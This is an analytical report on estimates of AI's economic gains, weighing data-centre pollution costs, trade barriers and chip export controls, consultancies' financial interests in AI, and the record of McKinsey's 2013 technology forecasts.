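Muller estimated what data centres' pollution costs the United States. He calculated the 2025 electricity use of about 2,800 data centres by assuming that each ran at 55% of its power capacity, then multiplied that use by the average emission rate of power plants in the region. To value the local pollution, he used a model that tracks how emissions spread and form fine particles in the air, how many people breathe them and how many die early as a result. He valued each death at $10 million, a figure that US regulators had used. For carbon dioxide he used about $190 a tonne, the Biden administration's estimate of the worldwide harm from each additional tonne.

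The total came to $24.6 billion a year. Climate damage accounts for $20.0 billion and air pollution for $4.6 billion, which at $10 million each is about 460 deaths. The total is sensitive to a few choices:

| Change | Damage, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 24.6 |
| Carbon dioxide valued at $50 a tonne | 9.9 |
| Stronger link between particles and deaths | 30.7 |
| Data centres run at 75% of capacity | 33.6 |

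Muller's method may understate the damage because it gives each data centre the average emissions of its regional grid, including the nuclear plants and wind farms that would have run anyway. If a new data centre makes coal and gas plants run more, it causes more pollution than the grid average. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* that data centres' large and nearly constant demand changes which plants run, so they model the power system itself.

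Another widely quoted estimate is higher, mostly because it looks further ahead. In late 2024, Han and co-authors, of Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, projected that air pollution from US data centres could cause up to 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030, according to Caltech's *Air Pollution and the Public Health Costs of AI*. They put the cost at nearly $20 billion a year. For 2023, the Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* puts the figure at about $5 billion, close to Muller's $4.6 billion for 2025. One would expect a larger gap, because Han's team counted illness and missed days of work and school, whereas Muller counted only deaths.

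Han and Muller differ on future damage. Masley, in *a crash course on us air pollution*, notes that a later version of Han's paper projects the $20 billion for 2028 instead of 2030. Muller estimated that the data centres planned in late 2025 would add $20.8 billion to the total damage. If air pollution keeps its current share of the total, its damage would reach about $8.5 billion a year once they were all running, less than half of Han's projection.

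Muller also left out generators at data centres. Han's team attributes hundreds of millions of dollars a year in health costs to backup diesel generators in northern Virginia, and the Federation of American Scientists cites $160 million a year for gas turbines at one AI data centre in Memphis. These amounts are small beside $24.6 billion, but on-site generation is growing. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

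None of these totals includes water. Muller mentions data centres' use of cooling water, along with noise and land use, as a source of local conflict but doesn't price it. A national price would be of little use anyway, because a litre of water costs a community much more in a dry region than in a wet one.

The harm and the benefits also fall in different places. In North Dakota, the damage from data centres' electricity is more than five times what the data-processing industry adds to the state's GDP, and in Wyoming it is about twice as much. California earns 37% of the industry's national GDP, but its data centres cause 2% of the damage. The damage spreads well beyond the states that host data centres, since fine particles drift downwind and carbon dioxide warms the whole planet.

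Charging data centres for this damage would not change much for AI users. The damage averages about $98 per MWh, and a tax of that size would add almost three-quarters to the commercial price of electricity. Based on the IMF's cost shares, that would raise costs by roughly 10% for a company that only operates data centres and by about 1% for an AI platform.

### The damage compared with the gains

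US data centres used 251 TWh of electricity in 2025. Muller's totals imply that each terawatt-hour released about 0.42 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, for a total of 105 million tonnes. At $190 a tonne, the climate damage is $20 billion. The table adds damage from air pollution and repeats the calculation for AI alone, which Muller assumes uses 15% of data centres' electricity, and for all existing and planned data centres together.

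| | AI's share, 2025 | All data centres, 2025 | All existing and planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TWh | 38 | 251 | 461 |
| Carbon dioxide, million tonnes | 16 | 105 | 193 |
| Climate damage, $ billion | 3.0 | 20.0 | 37 |
| Air pollution, $ billion | 0.7 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Total damage, $ billion | 3.7 | 24.6 | 45 |
| As a share of a gain of 1% of US GDP ($310 billion) | 1% | 8% | 15% |
| As a share of Acemoglu's 0.66% ($200 billion) | 2% | 12% | 22% |

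The figures for AI's share are too low for the years ahead because that share is growing, and most of the gain from AI is also still to come. The figures for all data centres are too high because they include every email server, as well as the cryptocurrency mines that cause a quarter of today's damage. A reasonable high estimate for the next few years would add the electricity use of every planned data centre to AI's present 38 TWh, giving about 250 TWh. That equals the present use of all data centres, so the middle column applies. Pollution would then cancel about 8% of a 1% gain and 12% of the gain Acemoglu estimates.

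AI's damage would offset a larger share of its gains at first. Acemoglu's gain builds up over ten years, so it would be worth only about $20 billion in the first year, and AI's present damage of $3.7 billion would offset almost a fifth of that. Muller similarly found that the damage would equal 12% of the benefit if AI had raised GDP by 0.1%, and 2.4% if the increase had been 0.5%.

The IEA projects that data centres worldwide will cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, roughly 2% of the power sector's total. At $190 a tonne, these emissions would cost $67 billion a year, which is 2.6% of the low end of McKinsey's 2023 range for generative AI ($2.6 trillion) and 0.4% of PwC's $15.7 trillion. Leaving out pollution therefore makes the projections slightly too high, but it can't explain why they are several times higher than Acemoglu's estimate.

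### What the consultancies counted

Some consultancy projections ignore these costs altogether, as critics sometimes claim. Goldman's projection of 1.5 points of US productivity growth has no cost of power, chips or pollution among its inputs, and PwC's 2018 report held everything other than AI equal. McKinsey's 2023 model partly accounts for these costs. It compares the cost of AI, including electricity and chips, with local wages, so those costs slow adoption in the model.

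McKinsey's 2018 simulation does not account for emissions. Its 4% deduction for "negative externalities", a term that usually includes pollution, covers only harm to workers and lost spending.

PwC included climate change in its 2025 projection. Its climate specialists first tried to estimate the damage from the loss of usable cropland and the effect of heat on workers. They found almost no difference by 2035 between low-emission and high-emission futures, and concluded that their model captured too few of the ways climate change harms the economy. PwC therefore took its 6.8% cut for climate damage from *The economic commitment of climate change*, a 2024 paper by Maximilian Kotz and co-authors that *Nature* later retracted. Central banks had used the same paper in their climate scenarios. In December 2025 PwC added a note saying that the researchers were revising the paper and that PwC might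 update its figures.

If the $132 trillion baseline in PwC's best scenario already includes the 6.8% cut for climate damage, the cut removed nearly $10 trillion, not much less than the $12 trillion that the scenario adds. The paper's range for the damage in 2035 was 3.6% to 15.5%, which would put the baseline between about $120 trillion and $137 trillion. Even before the retraction, the uncertainty about climate damage was therefore larger than the whole gain.

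None of this makes PwC's estimate of AI's contribution more cautious. The cut for climate damage covers all the world's emissions and is the same in every scenario, so it is no larger if the world builds many more data centres. PwC also built a separate model of how AI and climate interact. It estimates data centres' energy use and the share of renewable energy, but its listed outputs include no estimate of the harm caused by that energy use.

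### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

Some argue that AI could cut emissions elsewhere by more than data centres add. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently and carrying more power on existing lines, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030. In energy-intensive industries, AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points.

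But these savings, like many headline projections of AI's economic value, are estimates of what is possible. Data centres are already using power, while most of the savings have yet to happen and depend on companies overcoming obstacles that have held them back so far. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills. Policies that make electricity data open cover only 10% of the world's electricity use, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes a widening gap between the pace of AI construction and that of the reforms needed to support it.

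The damage estimates also leave out a second effect. If AI makes people richer, they will buy more, including things that take energy to make. The IEA, working with the OECD, estimated that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. That could cancel all of the 3% saving, and even a 1% rise is more energy than data centres are expected to use in 2030.

The extra energy would still cost much less than the growth is worth. The world's energy use emits roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so using 1% more energy with today's mix of fuels would add about 380 million tonnes, or $72 billion in damage at $190 a tonne. The IEA expects energy demand to rise by less than GDP, because most of AI's gains would come in services and in rich countries. World GDP would therefore have to grow by more than 1%, or over $1 trillion, to raise energy use by 1%, and the damage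 would be at most about 7% of the gain. The damage should be lower by 2035, because electricity is getting cleaner. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear will supply half of the world's power by the end of the decade. The agency also found that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

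## Trade barriers and a divided world economy

Most AI chips cross a border before anyone uses them, and many companies buy AI services from abroad. Trade barriers could therefore shrink both AI's contribution to growth and the baseline economy to which forecasters add it. McKinsey's 2018 simulation is especially vulnerable to them because it included growing globalisation as one source of AI's gains.

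### McKinsey's gain from data flows

McKinsey assumed that AI would increase the flow of data between countries and that this would add about 1.5% to world GDP by 2030, or roughly $1.2 trillion. The estimate builds on a 2016 study in which the McKinsey Global Institute compared the real economy with a hypothetical one with no cross-border flows. The study estimated that a decade of these flows had raised world GDP by 10.1%, worth $7.8 trillion in 2014, and that data accounted for $2.8 trillion of this. McKinsey's AI simulation used a rounded figure of 3% of GDP for the contribution of data, so the 1.5% assumption implies that AI would add half as much as all cross-border data flows had added before.

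These figures are hard to check because nobody can observe a world without data flows. Richer countries also send and receive more data, so some of the apparent effect may come from growth increasing data flows. McKinsey's researchers wrote in VoxEU's *The ascendancy of international data flows* that the evidence was "at best anecdotal", but then offered their own estimates. They also concluded that data flows contributed more to world GDP than trade in goods, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Digital Protectionism and Barriers to International Data Flows*.

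Globalisation has held roughly steady since 2018, with exports and imports together making up a little under 60% of world GDP in both 2018 and 2024, according to the World Bank. International internet capacity more than tripled over the same period, according to the research firm TeleGeography, but capacity measures how much data can cross borders, not what it is worth. The number of quotas, bans and similar limits on trade in AI-related goods rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024, according to World Trade Organization (WTO) figures reported by Samaa TV.

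Without any gain from data flows, McKinsey's net gain would fall from 16% to about 14.5%. The bigger risk is to McKinsey's other channels, such as automation, because they also need chips.

### How barriers could shrink AI's gains

A tariff on chips makes AI more expensive, so fewer tasks are worth automating. With computing costs falling by 22% a year, Aghion and Bunel expected about 50% of exposed tasks to be worth automating after ten years. On their inputs, a 25% tariff that raised the cost of AI by the full 25% would cancel about 11 months of that cost decline. The share would be roughly 47.5%, and their estimated productivity gain would fall from 6.8% to about 6.5%. The real effect should be smaller because chips are only part of the cost of AI.

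Export controls can do more damage than tariffs because they deny chips to some buyers at any price. PwC's 2018 projection is the headline figure most vulnerable to them, since China accounts for $7.0 trillion of its $15.7 trillion. If controls halved China's gain, the world total would drop to $12.2 trillion, even if every other country adopted AI exactly as PwC expected.

Rival economic blocs would also duplicate each other's spending. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to develop and has 100 million customers, so the development cost is $10 per customer. If two blocs each spent $1 billion on their own model for 50 million customers, the cost would be $20 per customer. The same applies to chip factories, which cost a great deal before they produce anything.

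Separate rules on data have a similar effect. A bank that can't send customer records abroad may have to run a different AI system in each country, or go without one. Researchers may also learn less from each other. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* found that 10% more trade between two countries in services delivered online was associated with 2.6% more citations between their AI patents. The relationship may not be causal, because countries with strong technology industries probably both trade more services and cite each other's patents more often.

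### Tariffs and export controls in late 2026

Tariffs have so far had little direct effect on American AI. Since January 2026 the United States has charged a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, but it exempted chips for US data centres. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with hardly any duty paid. A 25% duty on them would have been about $36 billion, or $72 billion over a full year. The full-year figure is about a tenth of what the five largest technology investors were expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

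The exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government was due to review it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States. Chinese analysts warned that this would raise costs across the supply chain, according to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The newspaper has an interest in criticising US tariffs, but a broad tariff should raise costs unless chipmakers absorb the duty.

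In November, the United States also proposed new tariffs on major trading partners, including the European Union and China, over what it called excess manufacturing capacity (AFP, *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China*, 2026). 안 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that the proposal leaves out semiconductors and IT equipment. It would therefore affect the wider economy much more than AI itself.

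Export controls have become much tighter. Chinese AI developers had got around limits on chip sales to China by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month. *The Business Times* cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

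That is a prediction about a rule that was barely two weeks old in early December, so nobody has measured its effect on AI development, let alone on GDP. Slower releases also don't translate directly into slower adoption, because a Chinese factory that has just started using AI can keep using last year's model.

### Estimates of what division would cost

*Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar et al., IMF, 2023) reviews models of trade barriers and finds long-run losses ranging from 0.2% to almost 7% of world output, depending on how high the barriers are and how easily firms can find other suppliers. If countries also stopped sharing technology, some could lose 8–12% of their output.

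Most of these losses would reduce baseline GDP rather than the gain from AI. A tariff on cars, for example, makes an economy poorer without making AI any less useful. The IMF paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2021) is more relevant because it models barriers between the world's main technology centres. It includes the loss of foreign knowledge and estimates losses of around 5% of GDP for many economies. But it predates generative AI and doesn't estimate how much of AI's gain would disappear.

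The WTO's 2025 simulations do include AI. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind them, in which many industries buy from one another and trade across borders. AI raises productivity by taking over some tasks from workers, and it also cuts the cost of trading, for instance by speeding up customs paperwork. In the most favourable scenario, world GDP is 13.2% higher after 15 years than it would be without AI. That is about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, twice the IMF's high estimate of AI's effect.

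The WTO ran four scenarios, which differ in how far poorer countries catch up in digital technology. If they don't catch up, AI raises incomes by 14% in high-income countries, 11% in middle-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. If low-income countries get better digital infrastructure and AI spreads widely, their gain rises to 15%. The global gain stays between 12% and 13% in all four scenarios, probably because low-income countries produce so little of the world's output. The poorest countries could therefore lose nearly half their gain if they were cut off from AI, and a global headline figure would hardly change.

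The WTO warns that geopolitical tension and fragmented trade could reduce AI's gains. Its scenarios don't estimate the size of that reduction or vary trade barriers between rich blocs, so they don't test the warning. The warning may well be correct, but a trade organisation has a natural interest in making it.

The trade results also depend heavily on how the economists built the model. The WTO's 2024 report projected that AI would raise trade by 14% by 2040. A year later the figure was 34–37%, even though the new model assumed smaller productivity gains. The new model also included ways for AI to cut trade costs and a fast-growing AI services industry that sells mostly across borders. *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth* (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025) rounded the new figure up and called it the "40 by 40" effect.

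### PwC's world of regional blocs

PwC's Tense Transition scenario for 2035 appears to provide the missing estimate of how regional blocs would affect AI's gains. In this scenario, companies lose the economies of global scale, and AI adds 8 points to GDP instead of 15.

But PwC didn't model trade barriers such as tariffs, export controls or limits on data. Its economic model has six inputs: baseline growth, AI adoption, the balance between tasks lost and created, energy efficiency, abandoned fossil-fuel assets and the share of renewable energy. Economists often use this type of model to study tariffs, so PwC could have included them.

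Instead, PwC represented a divided world through its assumptions about AI and climate policy. It assumed that a firm gets roughly half the productivity gain from AI that it gets in the best scenario. It also assumed that Western Europe and North America cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, while Asia-Pacific, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central and Eastern Europe follow a path to 2.5°C. PwC wrote that it meant this regional split to simulate fragmentation, not to forecast it.

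PwC's Tense Transition scenario can't show that regional blocs would halve AI's contribution, because PwC built roughly that reduction into the model. The scenario also combines a more divided world with less responsible use of AI by companies, so its results don't show what would happen if two rival blocs both used AI responsibly.

The four estimates leave the same gap:

| Estimate | Result | Includes AI's gains? | Includes trade barriers? |
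|---|---|---|---|
| Aiyar and colleagues, IMF | World output 0.2–7% lower | No | Yes |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, IMF | GDP about 5% lower in many economies | No | Yes, on technology |
| WTO | World GDP 12–13% higher by 2040 | Yes | No added barriers |
| PwC, Tense Transition | AI adds 8 points by 2035, not 15 | Yes | No, only lower productivity |

Subtracting the IMF's estimated losses from the WTO's projected gains wouldn't fill the gap, because it would assume that barriers reduce the baseline without affecting AI's contribution, and whether they affect that contribution is the question.

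### Rivalry could also speed AI up

Competition between countries may increase the gains from AI, because governments that fear falling behind spend more on it. According to the WTO, AI-related products received more than 15% of the world's subsidies at their recent peak, up considerably since 2010. Companies have their own reasons to invest, but a rival bloc gives their governments a reason to help them with money, land and electricity. Two blocs doing separate research also have two chances of finding a cheaper way to build AI.

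When chips and memory are scarce, though, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices rather than more AI. Governments also have to fund subsidies through taxes or borrowing, so estimates of the net gain should include that cost even when a subsidy speeds up AI.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, may do more to limit the damage. The best are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest American models. A company in Brazil can therefore use capable AI even if American developers stop selling to it. The WTO argues that developing countries' best immediate opportunity is to adapt existing models, which spares them the enormous cost of building their own.

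The projected productivity gains come mostly from using AI, not from developing it. Companies still need chips to run a downloaded model, and export controls could widen the gap between Chinese and American models. But a moderate lag would reduce the gains fairly little if adoption continues. In PwC's 2018 tests, reaching the same level of adoption ten years late reduced the 2030 gain by 29%. If the loss is roughly proportional to the delay, a one-year lag everywhere would reduce it by about 3%.

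## Who publishes the projections and how the headlines are made

Most publishers of the large projections earn money when companies spend on AI. Consultancies charge for advising on AI and installing it, market researchers sell data to AI companies, and investment banks collect fees when those companies raise money. This gives them a reason to favor large numbers, but it doesn't show that any of them inflated a projection.

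### What the publishers earn from AI

Accenture stopped reporting its AI revenue separately in December 2025 because AI had become part of nearly everything it did, according to Constellation Research's *Accenture says advanced AI is so pervasive it won’t break it out* (2025). In the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, generative AI brought in $2.7 billion of Accenture's $69.7 billion in revenue, or about 4%, Constellation Research reported. In the last quarter for which Accenture disclosed the figure, it was about $1.1 billion of $18.7 billion, or 6%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Accenture Stock Heads Toward 1-Month Low*.

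Other firms report much higher shares, partly because they count more kinds of work:

| Firm | Period | What the figure counts | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Year to August 2025 | Generative AI | 4% |
| Accenture | September to November 2025 | Generative AI, AI agents and AI in physical machines | 6% |
| BCG | 2025 | AI services | 25% |
| BCG | 2025 | AI- and tech-focused services | Over 40% |
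| Bain | Reported in May 2026 | AI- and tech-enabled consulting | About 30% of consulting revenue |
| McKinsey | Reported in August 2025 | Advice on AI and related technology | 40% |

Boston Consulting Group, or BCG (2026), gave only the 40% figure in its annual results. The 25% comes from Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). BCG's own release gives 25% as the *growth* of its AI services, so one of the two figures could be a mix-up, but they are compatible. BCG had expected AI to bring in about 20% of its 2024 revenue, according to the Miami Herald, which also reported Bain's share. If BCG's AI revenue then grew by 25%, it would have made up about 23% of total revenue in 2025.

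The 40% figure for McKinsey's AI work has referred to different things. In 2024, about 40% of its client projects involved AI, and the firm wouldn't say how much revenue they brought in, according to Insurance Journal's *McKinsey Sees AI Surge Boosting Consulting Amid Industry Slump* (2024). A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that AI and related technology made up 40% of McKinsey's revenue. Landymore's *McKinsey Terrified as It Realizes AI Can Do Its Job Perfectly* attributed this revenue to advice on AI, leaving out the related technology. City AM's headline, *AI-focused services make up 40 per cent of BCG’s 2025 revenue*, made the same omission with BCG's figure.

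AI also threatens this income. *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes pressure on Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms from clients who want them to pass on the savings from AI. Accenture still says AI helps its business. Fairfield reported in *Accenture CEO* (2026) that Accenture's revenue rose by $4.5 billion in the latest fiscal year, to $74.2 billion.

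Almost none of this revenue existed when Accenture, PwC and the McKinsey Global Institute published their first projections. As late as 2023, Accenture had $100 million in generative AI orders. The early projections could therefore help create a business, but not protect an existing one. PwC introduced its 2017 report as the first in a series that would help companies build a "clear and compelling business case" for investing in AI. When PwC announced its 2025 projection, it said it turns such research into services for clients, according to Bizcommunity. The announcement also listed PwC's alliances with AI suppliers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic.

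The McKinsey Global Institute is more independent of clients. McKinsey states that the firm's partners pay for the institute's research and that no business, government or other institution commissions it. By that account, no technology company paid for the $13 trillion figure. But the institute is not independent of McKinsey, because the partners who fund it share in the profits from AI advice and its directors were senior partners.

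### From "up to 14%" to a headline

PwC's projection has stayed in circulation the longest. The cover of the June 2017 report says world GDP "could be up to 14% higher" in 2030, while a page inside says it "will be up to 14% higher". A box headed "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction" warns that the gain might never show up in growth figures.

The next month, PwC's Romanian office said in a press release, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), that GDP "will be 14% higher". The trade site CIO Dive used the same words, so they probably came from PwC's publicity rather than a careless journalist. In *Artificial Intelligence and work*, a review of social science research, Deranty and Corbin (2022) also dropped "up to" from the 14% but kept it for the $15.7 trillion. They remarked that consultancies are "often adamant" about AI's potential to raise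 productivity.

PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate was still in a headline in May 2026. By then it was nine years old, and PwC had published a new projection with a different date and method. *AI’s $15.7 trillion global prize comes at a growing environmental cost* (2026), an article on the trade site Consultancy-me.com, covers a study by KPMG, one of PwC's main rivals. It attributes the $15.7 trillion to KPMG's study and doesn't mention PwC. It also calls the sum 28 times the size of the United Arab Emirates' economy, which compares PwC's figure in 2016 dollars with a present-day economy. The article discloses that KPMG is a commercial partner of the site.

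PwC also dropped the qualifier from its 2025 projection. It announced a gain of up to 15 percentage points, but a later PwC web page describes AI raising world GDP "by 15% within a decade", without "up to". This omission matters more than the one in 2017, because the 15 points are only PwC's best case, while the 14% was its main result. The more serious omission in 2017 was the warning that the figure wasn't a growth prediction.

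McKinsey's web summary left out the full paper's main caveat, that the 16% gain was an upper bound. A journalist who quoted the summary accurately would still have misled readers. By contrast, anyone who opened PwC's 2017 report could have found the warning about its figure.

### How honest methods can lean upward

A projection can come out too high without anyone exaggerating, if it covers only the uses of AI that look most promising. PwC, for example, picked out the most promising uses with the help of its own clients and advisers. Suppose ten possible uses are each worth $100 million, and honest experts' estimates range from $60 million to $140 million, with an average of $100 million. If a firm then studies only the five with the highest estimates, their average might be $120 million, because the firm has picked the uses that happened to be overestimated.

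Surveys can have a similar problem because people interested in AI are more likely to answer questions about it. McKinsey's latest annual AI survey drew 1,719 online responses, 36% of them from people at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which doesn't correct for having too many respondents from large companies or too many AI enthusiasts.

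Managers also expect change sooner than it comes. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that only about half that share reported such a reduction, yet the share expecting cuts in the coming year rose to 39%. These answers concern jobs, not profits, and the two surveys may have reached different people, but they are a reason for caution about any adoption curve based on what managers say.

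Large numbers also attract more attention. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that forecasters who gain most from publicity tend to publish forecasts further from the average. A forecaster who agrees with everyone else gets little credit for being right. This can push forecasts up or down, so it biases them upward only if readers and journalists repeat high figures more often than low ones.

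### What research on interested forecasters has found

*Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) compared investment analysts whose banks earned fees from the companies they wrote about with other analysts. The analysts with this conflict of interest gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-term growth. But their forecasts of near-term earnings, which investors can soon check, were generally no higher.

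Goldman's undated estimate of AI's potential is much larger than its dated forecast, which seems to fit this pattern. But the gap has an innocent explanation, because the two figures measure different things.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, makes a harsher argument. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects and found that planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine in ten. If these were honest mistakes, planners should have overestimated costs about as often and improved with experience. Accuracy hadn't improved in 70 years, so Flyvbjerg and his co-authors concluded that promoters were deliberately lowering the figures to get projects approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation.

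Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* that selection could produce the same pattern without deception. Governments tend to build the projects that look cheapest relative to their benefits, and those are disproportionately the ones whose costs were accidentally underestimated. The same objection applies to the ten uses of AI above. Strategic misrepresentation is also a weaker explanation for AI projections than for railway forecasts. A promoter who inflates passenger numbers may win funding for a specific line, but no contract depends directly on whether AI adds $10 trillion or $15 trillion to the world economy.

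In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consultancies profit by creating an impression of value, and that clients who rely on them gradually lose the ability to judge their work. On this view, a widely quoted projection is useful to a consultancy even if no client acts on it, because it makes the firm look like an authority on AI. This may explain why firms publish these reports for free. The argument doesn't show that the numbers are too high, since an accurate projection would also make a firm look authoritative.

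### Publishers that don't fit the pattern

Commercial interest doesn't fully determine what firms publish. In June 2024, Goldman published *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), which included an interview with one of its own sceptics, Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research. He doubted that about $1 trillion of planned spending on AI would pay off, because AI was expensive and couldn't solve problems complex enough to justify the cost. He argued that the internet, by contrast, had been a cheap alternative to existing businesses from the start. He also expected competition to wipe out any gains in efficiency, so that companies using AI wouldn't become more valuable.

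In the same publication, Joseph Briggs estimated that AI would raise US productivity by 9% and GDP by 6.1% over ten years. The bank had therefore published two opposing views together, and both served its customers, since some investors want to know which shares to buy and others which to avoid. Even Briggs's 9% was well below what the bank's 2023 estimate implied.

The press then simplified the sceptical view, just as it had simplified PwC's optimistic one. The London newspaper City AM ran the headline "Goldman Sachs: Tony Blair is wrong on AI" and presented Acemoglu's and Covello's doubts as the bank's own position, without mentioning Briggs. Goldman had published the interviews before the Tony Blair Institute released the report that the bank was supposedly answering.

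EY, another of the Big Four, sells advice on AI but was cautious about it in July 2026. Daco and Butman, in *Four AI misconceptions that deserve greater scrutiny*, argued that AI won't bring an immediate productivity boom and that recent US productivity gains are "not yet an AI story". They also warned that AI costs money every time someone uses it, and that several firms had reportedly used up a year's AI budget within months. McKinsey has also become more cautious. It now calls a lasting effect of AI on company performance "elusive", according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*.

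These examples are weaker evidence against bias than they seem. EY advises companies to redesign their processes and retrain their workers, and McKinsey complains that most companies use AI to speed up existing work without redesigning it. Consultancies sell help with those changes. They benefit when clients believe that AI's gains are both large and hard to get without advice, so a cautious view of the next two years suits them as well as an optimistic view of 2035. KPMG's Tareq Dreiza made both points in May 2026, when he called the $15.7 trillion "a reward for readiness".

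Forrester, a market-research firm that also advises companies on technology, is a better counterexample because it had as much reason as its competitors to publish a dramatic number. In 2023 it forecast that generative AI would replace about 2.4 million US jobs by 2030, while Goldman's long-run figure is roughly 11 million. The two forecasts have different time horizons, and both count jobs, not output.

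The heads of AI companies have the most to gain from high forecasts, and some of their forecasts are far above the consultancies'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that in a dream scenario, developing countries might grow by 20% a year. His incentives could explain the high figure, but so could his closer view of what the technology can do and his assumption of much more powerful AI than the consultancies assume.

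### Bias from interest and bias from method

The projections haven't grown with their publishers' financial stake in AI, as they should have if self-interest drove the numbers. McKinsey earned far more from AI in 2023 than in 2018, but its combined estimate for generative AI was only about half its earlier $13 trillion. PwC's best case was about one percentage point a year in both 2017 and 2025. This is only a rough test because the projections cover different technologies and periods. A firm may also have more reason to attract attention before a market exists than after.

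Whether a firm's discretionary choices raised or lowered its projection is more informative. Some of PwC's 2018 choices raised its total and others, such as assuming no adoption in India, lowered it. This looks more like a flawed method than a search for the largest number. There is more reason to suspect Accenture of such a search, because most of its projected gain came from a single modelling choice, although it also published the much smaller result without that choice.

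Self-interest is easiest to suspect when a publisher presents the same number differently to different readers. PwC, McKinsey and Goldman all included important warnings in their technical reports but left them out of a summary or press release. They may have done this only to save space, but then they should have cut warnings that a figure may be too low as often as warnings that it may be too high. PwC's technical report has both kinds. Counting which kind remains in summaries and press releases across many publishers would help show whether self-interest or brevity better explains the omissions.

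## How earlier technology projections turned out

A publisher's incentives can explain why a projection might be too high, but we can only tell whether it was by comparing it with the outcome. The main difficulty with older technologies is choosing which projections to check, because past examples can be found to support almost any conclusion.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how, in 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Even a long list of such failures, or of inventions that experts dismissed, would not show how often projections miss, because people forget the ones that came roughly right. A fairer test uses a list of projections compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

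### The twelve technologies McKinsey chose in 2013

In 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute examined more than 100 technologies and picked 12 that it thought would change the economy most. Its report *Disruptive technologies* estimated their combined impact at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year in 2025. Economists at the time expected world output to be about $100 trillion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *The $33-trn tech payoff*. The McKinsey estimate included consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out.

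McKinsey's summary of the report calls this estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive". But McKinsey Global Institute's *The disruptive dozen* (2013), an article about the same research, states that the impact "will reach" $14–33 trillion by 2025. Slow adoption can't disprove an estimate of potential, so the table below treats the ranges as forecasts, as the article did.

No statistical agency measures the value of these technologies as McKinsey defines it, so the verdicts are judgements based on how far each technology had spread by about 2025 and how much value each unit would need to create to meet the projection.

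| Technology | Projected value in 2025, $ trillion a year | Evidence of the outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet | 3.7–10.8 | About 6 billion people online, up from 2.7 billion in 2013 | Cannot score: most of the value has no price |
| Automation of knowledge work | 5.2–6.7 | Capable AI from late 2022, but little measured effect on output by 2025 | Below |
| Internet of Things | 2.7–6.2 | McKinsey's later figures imply about 3.0–4.5 | Probably within |
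| Cloud technology | 1.7–6.2 | Roughly $0.7 trillion of spending on public cloud services | Cannot score: free online services make up much of the value |
| Advanced robotics | 1.7–4.5 | About 4.7 million industrial robots in factories | Probably below |
| Autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles | 0.2–1.9 | A few thousand driverless taxis | Probably below |
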